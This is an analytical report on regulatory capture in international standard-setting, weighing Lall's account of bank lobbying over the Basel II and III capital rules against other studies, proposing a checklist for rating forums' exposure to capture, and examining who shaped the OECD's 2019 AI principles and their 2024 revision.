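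There is strong evidence that industry groups asked for these changes and that the Committee then made them, but it is harder to show that the Committee made them because the industry asked. Regulators may have found the industry's arguments convincing, and Basel I did need replacing. Lall's most useful source on this point is a former Committee member, who admitted that the Committee had gone too far in lowering capital requirements for traded assets and added that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks."

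### Did capital fall for large banks and rise for small ones?

Lall uses official impact studies to show that Basel II missed its own aims. American regulators estimated that capital requirements would fall by an average of 15.5% at banks using the advanced approach, though a trade press report, *QIS5 results show US right to worry*, puts the fall at 12.5%. Citing a global study, Lall reports that requirements would fall by up to 26.7% at banks using the advanced approach and rise by 1.7% at those using the standardised one, which he presents as a competitive gain for large banks at the expense of small ones.

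The Basel Committee's *Results of the fifth quantitative impact study (QIS 5)* (2006) do not support this. "Large" banks here are diversified, internationally active banks with more than €3 billion of core capital.

| Change in required capital compared with Basel I | Standardised approach | Advanced approach | Approach each bank was most likely to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks, G10 | +1.7% | −7.1% | −6.8% |
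| Smaller banks, G10 | −1.3% | −26.7% | −11.3% |
| Large banks outside the G10 and Europe | +1.8% | −29.0% | −20.7% |
| Smaller banks outside the G10 and Europe | +38.2% | −1.0% | +19.5% |

The rise of 1.7% applies to large G10 banks, none of which planned to use the standardised approach. The fall of 26.7% comes from a dozen smaller banks. Smaller G10 banks could expect a bigger average cut than large ones, partly because more of their lending went to households, and Basel II sharply reduced the capital needed for mortgages.

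Lall's complaint about the overall level of capital is better supported. The Committee had promised at least to maintain that level, but its own study predicted a fall at both large and smaller G10 banks. The Committee attributed part of the fall to the healthy economy at the time but could not say how much. Basel II already multiplied risk-weighted assets under the internal ratings approaches by 1.06, and a larger multiplier would have offset more of the fall. The Basel Committee (2006) reviewed the multiplier that May and left it unchanged.

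The complaint about competition also has some merit if the comparison is between banks that could afford models and banks that couldn't. Among large G10 banks that supplied figures for both methods, capital requirements were 13.3% lower under the simpler version of the internal ratings approach than under the standardised approach. *The Effects of Basel 2 on Italian Banks* found that requirements would fall for large international banks using the advanced methods and rise slightly for medium-sized banks using the standardised one.

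Smaller banks in poorer countries seem to have had the best case. The rise of 38.2% comes from a group of countries that included India, Brazil and Indonesia, but also Australia and Singapore. But the Basel Committee warned that the results might not be representative, and some of these governments had chosen higher weights than Basel II prescribed.

Lall goes further and blames Basel II for part of the financial crisis. European law applied the accord only from 2007, and the United States had not yet applied it when he wrote, but he argues that banks had been preparing for it since 2004. His best example is the British mortgage lender Northern Rock, which moved to the advanced approach in June 2007, and whose risk-weighted assets almost halved. In July it raised its dividend, and its chief executive explained that Basel II had left it with surplus capital. When it collapsed soon afterwards,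 its capital was about 2% of its total assets.

That is a fairly direct link between the rule and a failed bank. Lall mostly shows that the wider boom in mortgage securities accelerated after the accord came out. He accepts that low American interest rates in the same years set off the housing bubble. Basel II may well have made the crisis worse, but his figures can't show by how much.

### Why arriving early might matter

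Many small banks, though part of the industry, disliked Basel II. Mattli and Woods's framework can explain why an industry beats the public, but it is less useful for explaining why one part of the industry beats another, which Lall attributes to timing.

Lall argues that people with friends among the regulators hear of new plans first. They can then propose ideas before there is a draft, and regulators who lack their technical knowledge ask them to help write it. By the time other groups read the draft, the regulators would have to throw away years of work to satisfy them. In the 2014 version of the argument, Lall adds that some of the experts who develop a proposal may have lobbied for it, in which case the pressure to keep it also comes from the people developing it.

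He argues that having contacts differs from having a lot of money, since the five American banks with the most influence on Basel II held only 36% of American deposits. But that is a large share for five banks in a country with thousands, and it does little to separate contacts from wealth because the biggest banks had both.

The claim that early choices are hard to reverse rests partly on an interview with the vice-president of an American association of small banks. Lall quotes what seems to be the same remark differently in two accounts. In the 2009 account, the official recalls that by the time the association got involved, the models were "already seen as the way to go". In the 2012 account, they were "already set in stone". The theory requires the choice to have been fixed, as the 2012 wording suggests, but the 2009 wording describes a prevailing opinion that a good argument might still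 have changed. The 2002 protest in Cape Town is better evidence, because the objectors there tried and failed.

Lall expects an early start to matter only if negotiators don't have to win real approval at home. If exporters help write the first draft of a trade treaty that parliament must ratify, for example, farmers who first see the text at ratification can still persuade members to vote it down. Because the negotiators know this, they have a reason to consult the farmers before they sign. Without such a vote, the exporters' draft is likely to stand. Lall concedes that legislatures usually had to endorse the Basel accords, but he thinks the rules were too technical for them to scrutinise properly.

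That concession makes the theory harder to test, because ratification can be called a formality when late objectors fail and a real check when they succeed. For a fair test, researchers would have to decide beforehand which legislatures can check an agreement.

Events in the United States after 2004 suggest that a deal made in Basel was less final than Lall implies. Eubanks (2006), in *The Basel Accords*, reports that in September 2005 American regulators announced they were revising their plans, which applied Basel II only to a small number of large banks. They were also considering changes to Basel I, which mattered more to most other banks. American community banks had arrived too late to change the accord, but most of them would not have to follow it. Elsewhere, *Why do countries implement Basel II* finds that governments adopted the accord very unevenly, often only in part or after delays.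 The large banks that wanted internal models kept them, but an early start in an international negotiation may count for less once national authorities write the rules that banks must obey.

### How often the banks lost

Lall's four examples are all victories for the industry. Judging how powerful the banks were also requires knowing what they asked for and didn't get.

*Transnational regulatory capture* (Young 2012) uses archives and interviews with people who helped make Basel II. Young agrees with Lall about the lobbyists' access, which Young calls unprecedented. But he finds that access often brought them no influence, and that some of the influence they did have made the rules stricter. He concludes that scholars should stop treating capture as all or nothing and ask when lobbying works.

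Young's earlier doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. He found several important cases of influence. A campaign's success depended strongly on whether firms disagreed with one another. Influence required several conditions at once, a combination he called "highly fragile".

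This is a serious problem for the simplest reading of Lall, in which a closed committee and well-connected banks are enough to produce capture. It is less of a problem for Mattli and Woods, who also expect outcomes to depend on a combination of conditions. Their framework even allows for disagreement among firms, since a company hurt by existing rules can become an entrepreneur for change. Capture is still possible where lobbying made rules stricter, because strict rules can also suit established banks.

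In 2015 Goldbach tried to measure the influence of nine national, transnational and international actors by comparing what each wanted on each issue during the negotiations with the final text. An actor scored 1 if it supported something the accord included, −1 if it supported something the accord left out or openly opposed something the accord included, and 0 otherwise.

The Basel Committee had the highest success rate of the three most active participants, with 28 proposals adopted and 17 rejected (62%). American regulators had 18 adopted and 18 rejected (50%), and transnational banks had 17 adopted and 26 rejected (about 40%). An industry in full control of its regulator should have a higher success rate than the banks had.

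These totals, however, give every proposal equal weight. Permission to use internal models was probably worth more to the large banks than a dozen smaller points, and a lobby may ask for things it doesn't expect to get. The Committee's good score is also slightly misleading, because an idea that began with the IIF in 1997 would count as a success for the Committee too once the Committee had adopted it. The figures show that the banks lost often, but not whether they lost on what mattered most to them.

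Goldbach concludes that two kinds of coalition shaped Basel II at the same time. International banks and regulators from several countries worked together for common rules, while politicians and firms within a single country worked together to protect that country's competitive position. Because the Committee decided by unanimity, the national coalitions could sometimes succeed even when they arrived late. If firms raised enough alarm at home, their regulator might hold up the whole agreement. American banks, for example, objected to a new charge for operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud or computer failure) because it would have applied to them but not to the securities firms they competed with.

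Latecomers to the negotiations therefore had a better chance than Lall allows, provided their country had a seat on the Basel Committee. The Indian and Chinese central banks could not threaten a veto because their countries had no seat.

Later evidence also points to national coalitions. Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022), in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, used leaked reports to work out the positions of regulators from five countries on 30 issues, eight from Basel II and 22 from Basel III, and compared them with the positions of each country's largest bank. Regulators opposed a proposal 36 times, and every time their largest bank opposed it too. But in 83 other cases the largest bank objected and the regulator did not. The positions of small banks had no clear effect.

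The regulators thus sided with their biggest bank in 36 of the 119 cases in which it objected, or about 30%. In 28 of those 36 cases, the rule threatened to hurt that bank more than its foreign rivals. The 30% figure may be somewhat low, because Haselmann and colleagues assumed that a regulator had no objection if they found no report of one. Most of the issues date from after the crisis, so the numbers are only a rough guide to Basel II. They suggest that large banks had real influence over what regulators opposed, but nothing like a general veto.

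All this makes the powerful-state explanation more plausible than Lall thought. He rejected the political scientist Duncan Wood's view that American power mattered most, pointing out that members of Congress had complained about harm to their own regional banks. But a government can pursue the interests of its largest banks while harming smaller ones. The preferences of national regulators clearly mattered in Basel, and they partly reflected what those regulators' largest banks wanted.

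### How much of the framework survives

On the four conditions, the Committee's exposure to capture during these negotiations was high for access and for oversight, despite the public drafts. It was also high for salience, since hardly anybody except bankers and their supervisors followed the subject. It was probably only medium for outside information. Economists at two central banks had questioned the banks' rating systems, the International Monetary Fund had criticised their market risk models, and newspapers had reported the losses of early 1999. There was evidence against the banks' claims, but nobody with a place in the negotiations had enough reason to press it. This is consistent with Mattli and Woods's view that information needs an organised interest behind it.

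Lall's point about timing also holds in a weaker form. An early start gave the IIF a large advantage on internal models, and the right to comment on the 2001 draft was much less useful. This is a good reason to consider whether other groups can take part from the start when rating access. An early start was not always decisive, though, and a country with a veto could make up for a late one.

Capture is the least well-supported claim. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Lall has good evidence that the industry acted on purpose and that the rules moved towards what it wanted. He has weaker evidence that the public was worse off, and that lobbying, rather than persuasion on the merits or national rivalry, caused an appreciable part of the change. It is safer to say that the large banks heavily influenced some valuable provisions.

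A single negotiation cannot show which conditions mattered. The Committee was closed, lightly supervised and obscure, so any of these might have helped the banks, or none of them. Lall also chose a case that had already ended badly, and he developed his argument about timing from the same events he used to test it. A better test would keep the same Committee and industry but change one or two conditions. The 2008 crisis came close to providing one, because it made bank capital a public issue and Lall had already predicted that Basel III would also fail.

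## After the 2008 crisis: what public attention and wider access changed

The 2008 financial crisis changed both the demand-side and supply-side conditions in Mattli and Woods's framework. Bank capital, which hardly anyone outside finance had followed, became a subject for world leaders. In March 2009 the Basel Committee decided to admit all the countries of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Brazil. If the framework is right, banks should have found it harder to shape Basel III in their favor than Basel II. Other forums, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), let in more outsiders without a comparable crisis, so their experience gives some idea of the effect of access alone.

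### Why business wins on issues few voters follow

The best-known argument that public attention weakens the political power of business comes from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. His *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to job losses and undo bargains between workers and managers, but voters rarely notice the rules that allow or prevent them. Parties and parliaments largely leave the subject to organised managers.

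Culpepper thinks managers owe this influence to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' deference, not to campaign donations. Politicians win few votes by mastering takeover law, so it is easier for them to refer the question to a committee of experts, many of whom are managers or owe their seats to companies. Journalists also rely on managers, who know the subject and can supply a good quote. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes a Dutch committee on takeovers that managers dominated. The committee preserved companies' defences against hostile bids, which was what the managers most wanted, though it might look like a failure to outsiders.

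Once voters care about an issue, deferring to managers becomes risky for a politician. The book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." But public attention is limited. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, expects voters to influence policy on a small number of issues, and only if they can get the same news. A subject's salience can also change, as FAOS's *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* (2021) points out in a summary of later research. Bank capital drew more public attention after the crisis, though it was just as technical in 2009 as it had been in 1999.

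Research on other kinds of law broadly supports Culpepper. *When and why does business lose* examined 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010 and the positions of more than a thousand interest groups. Business was less successful overall than citizen groups, but it could protect its interests when few groups disagreed or when the elected European Parliament had a restricted role. According to an article in American Affairs, Mark Smith studied more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public supported its position.

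Public attention doesn't guarantee that business will lose, however. When Swiss voters considered an inheritance tax, business associations called it a killer of small and medium-sized firms, the press repeated the phrase, and voters rejected the tax. Bankers' bonuses were among the most contentious issues after the crisis. The European Union capped them, but Macartney, Howarth and James (2020), in *Bank Power and Public Policy since the Financial Crisis*, report that five years after Congress passed its main reform law, American authorities had made no significant progress in reducing the overall level of bankers' pay. Public anger was intense in both places, so something else must explain the difference.

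### Lall's forecast and what the Basel Committee adopted

Lall predicted in October 2009 that the conditions behind Basel II would prevent "any meaningful progress" on a successor. He argued that the banks had again reached the regulators first. In October 2007, a few months into the crisis, senior members of the IIF, the large banks' lobby, spent a weekend in Washington praising central bankers, giving them awards and putting on a private circus in a museum. The IIF also set up a committee to write voluntary standards before governments could act. In April 2009 the G20's leaders agreed to leave minimum capital levels unchanged until recovery was assured.

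Two months after Lall's forecast, the Basel Committee published far-reaching proposals for higher capital, and it agreed on the main rules of Basel III by the end of 2010. The clearest change was in the quality of capital. The earlier accords set a minimum of 8%, but only 2 percentage points had to be capital that absorbs losses most reliably, chiefly shareholders' money. Much of the rest could be weaker substitutes, such as certain long-term debts. Basel III raised the 2% to 4.5% and added a 2.5% buffer, so an ordinary company loan of 100 required 7 from shareholders instead of 2. A stricter definition of capital made the real increase larger.

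The forecast was wrong on that comparison. Lall attributes the proposals to a change of forum. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, elected leaders in the G20 took over the agenda from central bankers, and the leaders' meetings attracted far more scrutiny. The head of the IIF complained that "political forces are driving the reform agenda." Then economies began to recover, public pressure eased, and the details went back to the Committee's closed subcommittees, where the banks won concessions.

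This account fits the framework well, perhaps because Lall wrote it afterwards. In 2009 he said the G20's Pittsburgh summit that September had brought no progress, but in the later article he credits it with ordering the Committee to write the new rules. He also says early lobbying mattered less at the G20 because its agreements needed real approval at home, but parliaments do not vote on a summit declaration. Public attention faded just as the work moved behind closed doors, so the sequence can't show which of the two helped the banks.

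The dispute over how much capital to require shows the value of outside information. In June 2010 the IIF estimated that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015 and destroy more than nine million jobs. In August an official study that the Committee took part in estimated the lost output at 0.38% over five years, about an eighth as much. Regulators had this evidence against the industry's figure before they settled the new minimum, but they still chose a modest one. Economists at the Bank of England argued in 2011 that the best ratio would be at least twice that minimum.

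### How far lobbying weakened Basel III

The most detailed check on the banks' influence is *When Does Finance Win?* (Commain, 2022), a doctoral thesis from the University of Luxembourg. Commain divided Basel III into 29 issues and compared the Committee's first draft on each with the final standard and, where it existed, the European law that applied it. The rules became less strict on 17 issues and stricter on two, with no clear change on the other ten. The weakened rules included several that apply to most of a bank's business, such as the standard risk weights for loans.

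Commain then used software to work out what 817 organisations and individuals had asked for in public consultations between 2008 and 2020. He counted a success whenever a rule moved at least significantly in the direction a group wanted. European financial groups took a position 1,051 times and succeeded 541 times. They wanted stricter rules in only eight cases.

An industry that wins about half the time has influence but not control. But the tally counts each organisation separately on each issue, so if fifty banks ask for the same concession and get it, they count as fifty successes. The thesis also measures changes from the first draft, not from Basel II, so a regulator can propose a very strict rule, retreat halfway, and still leave banks with a much tougher rule than before.

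Commain's results are therefore consistent with the rise in capital requirements. They also suggest that Lall's later article, written while parts of Basel III were unfinished, overstated some of the banks' victories.

| Rule | What large banks asked for | Position at the end of 2010, according to Lall | Weakening from first draft to final rule, according to Commain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio (capital as a share of all assets, ignoring risk weights) | A non-binding rule | 3%, non-binding until at least 2018 | Limited |
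| Extra capital for banks whose failure would endanger the system | A non-binding rule | Left to supervisors' discretion | Limited |
| Cash and easily sold assets to survive a short panic | A milder test and a wider choice of assets | Both granted | Very important |
| Stable funding over a longer period | A non-binding rule, with more credit for customers' deposits | Both granted, non-binding until at least 2018 | Very important |

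Basel II had neither a leverage ratio nor extra capital requirements for the biggest banks. Commain therefore regards the introduction of both, even with limited concessions, as a larger defeat for the banks than an unchanged draft that had proposed little.

Commain also looked for combinations of conditions under which lobbying succeeded or failed. When a rule was complicated and political leaders had not committed to tightening it, a small group of financial firms could win large concessions by coordinating or by objecting forcefully. This is close to what Culpepper calls quiet politics. Even strong lobbying won only limited concessions when the rule was simple and leaders had committed to tightening it. Commain measured news coverage as well, but he explains the results mainly by complexity and leaders' commitments. Public attention may therefore do little to change a technical rule until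 a politician promises something specific enough for others to check.

Such promises can also weaken over time. At Hangzhou in 2016, the G20 asked the Committee to finish Basel III without significantly increasing overall capital requirements. Center Forward's *Basel III Endgame* (2024) says that the stated purposes of the final package, published in December 2017, included making banks' risk calculations more credible and their capital levels easier to compare. The package raised the minimum for large banks only slightly. Finadium's *Basel III capital ratios for largest global banks at highest level* reports an average increase of 2.4% in the amount required, so a bank that had needed 100 would need 102.4.

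But the package also limited the use of internal models, which the large banks had won in Basel II. A bank's own calculations can no longer reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard method's figure. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's models give 50, the bank must use 72.5. In 2010 associations of credit unions and small American banks had asked the Committee to rely less on internal models, and Lall thought they had come too late. The floor suggests that an early advantage can last well over a decade without being permanent.

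Banks seem safer than they were before the crisis. According to Finadium, large banks' best-quality capital averaged 13.1% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022. The Basel Committee (2022) concluded that the reforms had helped make banks more resilient and found no considerable evidence that they had harmed lending. The Committee was judging its own work, and banks might have raised more capital after such a crisis even without the reforms. However, Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee publishes evaluation of the impact and efficacy* (2022) reports that resilience improved most at the banks that the reforms affected most, which makes the Committee's case more persuasive.

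Lall correctly predicted that large banks would weaken the proposals, but he was wrong that they could prevent meaningful reform. Public attention was probably decisive at the start, when it gave leaders a reason to demand new rules. It had much less effect on the technical details that regulators settled later. Macartney and colleagues find a similar mixture of wins and losses across bank regulation since 2008.

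### What happened when forums opened up

The Basel Committee's new members were all governments, so its enlargement gave India and China a seat but did nothing directly for bank customers. Anyone could respond to its consultations, but even after a crisis that cost the public a great deal, banks sent in the most documents. Commain found only a few campaign groups and private citizens among the rest, and about 90% of all the positions he identified favoured less strict rules. The wider survey by Pagliari and Kevin Young showed a similar imbalance, with unions, campaigners and researchers making up under 10%.

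At the WTO, the mix of interest groups was more balanced. In 1996, it began admitting them to its ministerial conferences, where trade ministers make its most important decisions. Hanegraaff, Beyers and Braun (2011), in *Open the door to more of the same?*, traced 1,992 groups that attended or could have attended seven conferences up to 2009. Attendance grew from 108 groups in 1996 to 812 in 2005, then fell to 395 in 2009. The business share went from 35% at the first conference to 33% at the last, and the NGO share from 36% to 39%, although critics had feared that business would crowd out everyone else.

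Supporters of openness, who had expected a wider range of interests, were also disappointed. Agriculture's share of the economic groups rose from 11% to 42%. Countries that joined the WTO after its founding supplied only 13 of the 1,992 groups. Few organisations kept coming back, which matters because experience and contacts take years to build.

None of these groups could enter the rooms where governments negotiated, and they received much the same badges as journalists. A few belonged to their country's official delegation, but they were bound to confidentiality and still could not attend the main talks. People involved said in interviews that interest groups had little influence during the conferences but could use them to build coalitions. The study counts who came, so it can't show whether trade rules improved, but it suggests that campaigners will attend when they care about the subject.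 Trade had become controversial by the late 1990s, when it began to affect food safety, the environment and public health, whereas bank capital has rarely attracted the same interest.

In *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* (2017), the legal scholar Ayelet Berman separates two problems that wider access might address. "Representational capture" occurs when regulators hear mainly from one side. "Information capture" occurs when regulators depend on an industry's knowledge and the industry uses this to shape the rules in its favor. Admitting a consumer group may help with the first problem, but it will do little for the second if the group has to rely on the companies' data.

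Berman's example of unequal representation is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards. Industry associations and consumer groups can become observers on the same formal terms, but industry associations vastly outnumber consumer groups. The Commission debated labels for genetically modified food for twenty years before it adopted the consumers' position. Berman says the delay plausibly reflects the industry's power. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because governments also disagreed about the labels.

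For medicines, the excluded group was part of the industry itself, the manufacturers of generic drugs. Drug regulators from the United States, the European Union and Japan wrote common standards with the associations of companies that develop patented drugs. They intended the standards for new medicines, but regulators also applied them to generic copies. Berman reports that experts consider this scientifically unjustified, and it raises costs for the poorer generic manufacturers. A later reform gave those manufacturers some rights to take part, though not equal ones, but the standards were already in use by then.

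### Do businesses keep one another in check?

Counting business respondents can exaggerate business power if the respondents want different things. Pagliari makes this point about finance, where banks often disagree among themselves, and large companies that use financial services are active in consultations and can have interests of their own. Young, studying Basel II, also found that lobbying worked less well when firms were divided. After the crisis, once British banks realised that the government would impose structural reforms, each began to fight for its own position. Culpepper suggests that a government can use such divisions to play companies off against one another.

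The divisions helped the public less than one might hope on Basel III. Credit unions supported extra capital requirements for the biggest banks, but few other businesses asked for stricter rules. Banks in Canada, Switzerland and the United States opposed the Committee's leverage ratio because it was stricter than the national ones they already had to meet. Otherwise, they might have wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rule. Companies outside finance often took the banks' side. Commain found that, on complicated rules, a large, coordinated coalition with enough members from outside finance could win concessions even against political leaders' commitments.

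Rivalry probably protects the public best when a rule would favour one group of firms at another's expense, as with the standards for medicines. It protects the public less on matters like capital rules, where two competing banks can still agree that both should hold less capital.

### When regulators come to think like the industry

Rules can also favour an industry because regulators sincerely share its view of the problem. Pagliari calls this intellectual capture, a broader term that includes the cultural capture James Kwak describes. Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's financial regulator, said after the crisis that authorities had been prone to "regulatory capture through the intellectual zeitgeist", meaning a climate of opinion that made the bank lobbies' arguments persuasive. The economist Willem Buiter thought the US Federal Reserve had become too sensitive to Wall Street's fears.

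One of the two main explanations is that regulators absorbed ideas popular in universities as well as banks, above all the belief that financial markets price risk accurately and correct their own mistakes. The other is regulators' daily contact with the financial industry. The economists James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine compare regulators to referees who come to favour the home team because its supporters fill the stadium. Kwak expects the effect to be stronger for complex problems, when regulators can't tell which theory is right.

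The four conditions largely leave out what regulators themselves believe. A forum could admit everyone, publish its minutes, attract public interest and have access to independent data, and its officials might still ask only the questions that the industry thinks important. Mattli and Woods come close to addressing this when they require reformers to share an idea of how to regulate, but that requirement covers the people who want change, not the regulators.

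Intellectual capture is very hard to rate from outside. If regulators agree with an industry, the industry may have captured their thinking or may simply be right. Carpenter and Moss's test of deliberate action by firms is also hard to apply, since an economics department can spread a harmful idea without the firms' help. One possible sign of capture is a forum that takes its definitions, measurements or models from the firms it regulates and never compares them with alternatives. Another is staff whose careers have included both regulation and industry. Lall reports that a prominent member of the Basel Committee during the Basel III talks had been head of regulatory policy at the investment bank Merrill Lynch until 2008, and had urged regulators in 2007 to avoid a "knee-jerk reaction" to the crisis. He may have held the same views in both jobs. Signs like these are too uncertain to justify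 a score, so they belong in a note beside the ratings.

### A checklist for rating forums

The evidence from banking and trade supports keeping all four conditions, but with clearer thresholds. The low, medium and high ratings are judgements made for this report, and another careful reader might rate a forum one step higher or lower.

| Condition | Low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure |
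|---|---|---|---|
| **Access:** who takes part? | Other groups enter from the start on equal terms | Other groups have a regular place, but they enter late or have fewer rights | Only governments and invited firms take part |
| **Oversight:** who can check the forum? | Records are public and somebody can review decisions | Some records are public, or outsiders have limited powers of review | Records are secret and nobody outside can demand answers |
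| **Salience:** who follows its rules? | The public pays attention to them | Campaigners and the general press follow them from time to time | Only specialists follow them |
| **Outside information:** can outsiders check claims about the industry? | They have independent evidence | They have independent evidence on some claims, or need the firms' cooperation to get it | They can check claims only against what firms disclose |

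A chance to comment on a finished draft is not enough by itself to move a forum from high to medium on access, because it may change little, as the Basel consultations show. A high rating is also fairly common. Berman cites an OECD survey of fifty international organisations, most of which choose which outside groups may take part in their rule-making. Hanegraaff and colleagues describe the WTO as among the least open of all international organisations, even though it admits hundreds of groups to its conferences.

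Each stage of regulation needs its own ratings, because a single rating for the whole process would hide the point at which the industry had its best opportunity. Basel III's exposure on salience was low when G20 leaders set the agenda in 2009 but had risen by the time specialists negotiated the details. The rules could change again during implementation. European law was weaker than the Basel standard on eight of the 20 issues that Commain could compare, although most of the differences were small.

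An assessment of access should also consider when each group joined. The list of participants at the final meeting may include unions and consumer groups that first saw the text after companies had helped write it. Better evidence is who advised the forum before it published a draft, and whether anyone who joined later changed a major provision. If the early advisers were all officials and companies, the access rating should be worse than the final list suggests.

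The ratings should not be added together, because this evidence does not show that the four conditions matter equally or that a good score on one makes up for a bad score on another. They also need a date, because between the 2009 Pittsburgh summit and the 2016 Hangzhou summit the same group of governments went from demanding higher capital requirements to asking the Committee not to raise them significantly.

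## The OECD and its AI principles, 2016–2026

In May 2019 the OECD adopted the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence. It also published the names of the people who advised it before there was a draft, so outsiders can check who had the early start that Lall thought decisive in the Basel case.

### How the OECD makes a standard

The OECD has 38 member countries, most of them rich, though Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico also belong. Each has a seat on the Council, which decides by consensus. Committees of national officials do the detailed work with help from the OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat. The Digital Policy Committee handles AI, and in 2022 it set up a Working Party on AI Governance.

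Consensus gives every government a possible veto. An AI company that dislikes a draft standard would therefore need to persuade only one government to hold it up, much as banks could in the Basel negotiations.

The AI principles are soft law. According to the notes published with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), governments that sign up to a Recommendation should do their best to carry it out. The first half of the principles sets out five values for anyone who builds or runs AI systems: broad benefits for people and the planet, respect for human rights, transparency, safety, and accountability. The second half advises governments to pay for research, support the infrastructure that AI needs, write flexible rules, prepare workers for change, and cooperate with one another.

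### Who prepared the 2019 principles

The OECD began work on AI with a forum in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 the committee agreed to form an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's final paper into a draft Recommendation and approved it in mid-March 2019. Ministers adopted it on 22 May, and a month later the leaders of the G20 welcomed principles drawn from it.

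The OECD lists 55 members of the expert group. Sorted by the delegation or employer they came from, they divide as follows.

| Type of member | Number |
|---|---|
| Governments and the European Commission | 33 |
| Companies | 9 |
| Universities and research institutes | 5 |
| Campaign groups and other civil society | 4 |
| Trade unions | 2 |
| Engineers' associations | 1 |
| UNESCO, a United Nations agency | 1 |

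Some of these labels are rough. Several people on government delegations were academics, including both of Japan's members, and OpenAI, counted here as a company, was still a non-profit.

Companies had nine seats, while unions and civil society together had six. Those six were still 27% of the members from outside government, a far larger share than such groups had in the financial consultations that Pagliari describes. Governments also kept the leading roles. A South Korean vice-minister chaired the group, and none of the four people who moderated its two subgroups worked for a company.

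USCIB (2019), an American business association, applauded the principles and considered it important that they were "not prescriptive". In a later note to its members, it wrote that experts from Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had "actively shaped" the Recommendation. A lobby has a reason to exaggerate its achievements to the companies that fund it, so the note is better evidence of access than of influence.

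The geographical gaps were larger. The group had no delegation from China, India or any African country, although Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates sent people despite not being OECD members.

### Four advisory bodies with unequal means

The expert group's business and union members came partly through standing advisory bodies, which also attend the committee's ordinary meetings but have no vote. Business at OECD (BIAC) represents national business federations, and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) represents unions. The Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) represents campaign groups, and the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC) represents the engineers and technical organisations that keep the internet running.

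Their formal rights in the digital committee look similar, but business and unions have a wider role elsewhere in the organisation. The OECD dates the business body's official status to a 1962 Council decision, and that body's leaders meet the member countries' ambassadors every year. TUAC's *Your Partner at the OECD* (2025) describes a role for unions from policy committees up to ministerial meetings. CSISAC, by contrast, exists specifically to represent civil society at the digital committee. The Internet Society's *OECD Welcomes Formation of The Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC)* (2009) records that the engineers joined the same area of work in 2009.

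The differences in staff and money are greater. Business at OECD's *Secretariat* page lists 18 people, including two interns and three employees on loan from companies, one of them a tax specialist from Amazon. More than 20 companies, among them Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, support the organization with voluntary payments or staff. TUAC, which its affiliated unions fund, had a staff of eight in 2025, according to On Think Tanks' *Trade Union Advisory Committee to the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development*. Campaigners have had to rely on one another. In *OECD Events*, CSISAC thanks two digital-rights groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and European Digital Rights, for supporting its attendance at a round of committee meetings.

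Business probably has a larger advantage than the size of its office suggests. Only one policy manager at Business at OECD leads on AI, and a union or campaign group could assign about as many people. But that manager can call on specialists whom companies already employ. Business at OECD's *Competitive Through Connections* (2026) reports that more than 3,500 business delegates attended OECD meetings in 2025, across all subjects. Business at OECD's own digital committee meets twice a month.

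The non-business groups do not seem to have felt shut out. In the OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021), which covers the Digital Policy Committee under its former name, the business, union and civil society bodies all said they were satisfied with their part in its work. The evaluators cited the drafting of the AI principles as good practice for other committees and recommended that the committee keep a balance among the interests that civil society groups represent. They also found that fewer officials were coming from national capitals than before the review period began in 2009. This decline may matter for capture, because a diplomat stationed in Paris who covers a dozen subjects is likely to depend more on other people's technical knowledge than a ministry's own AI specialist would.

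### The 2024 revision

The OECD revised the principles after chatbots and image generators became popular. It first changed the definition of an AI system, which the committee and its working party agreed in October 2023 and the Council adopted in November. The new definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Ministers adopted the other changes on 3 May 2024. These added references to disinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability, and a call for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm.

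The process relied more on government officials than it had in 2018. The working party prepared a report on how governments had used the principles and sent its delegates a questionnaire in December 2023. By then 46 countries had signed up to the principles, but the OECD (2024) had answers from only 17 respondents on the opportunities of advanced AI and seven on its risks. The OECD's official history of the revision mentions no new expert group with seats for unions and campaigners, although the advisory bodies could still attend the working party.

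The OECD has had a permanent expert network since 2020, and companies hold prominent places in it. The OECD chose the American delegate Adam Murray, Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft and Barry O'Brien of IBM to moderate the network's working group on putting the principles into practice. All three had belonged to the 2018–19 group. Unlike most interest groups at the WTO, Microsoft and IBM kept participating, and the same people represented them in drafting the principles and in advising on how to apply them. A later group on the future of AI had more mixed leadership. Its co-chairs were Francesca Rossi of IBM; a German labour ministry official; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

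### Guidance for companies

The principles leave each company to work out what "accountability" or "transparency" requires. The OECD (2026) tried to be more specific in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the Digital Policy Committee and the Investment Committee approved on 26 January 2026. It released the guidance in February at an AI summit in India. The guidance is voluntary and covers companies that supply money, data or equipment for AI, companies that develop it, and ordinary businesses that use it.

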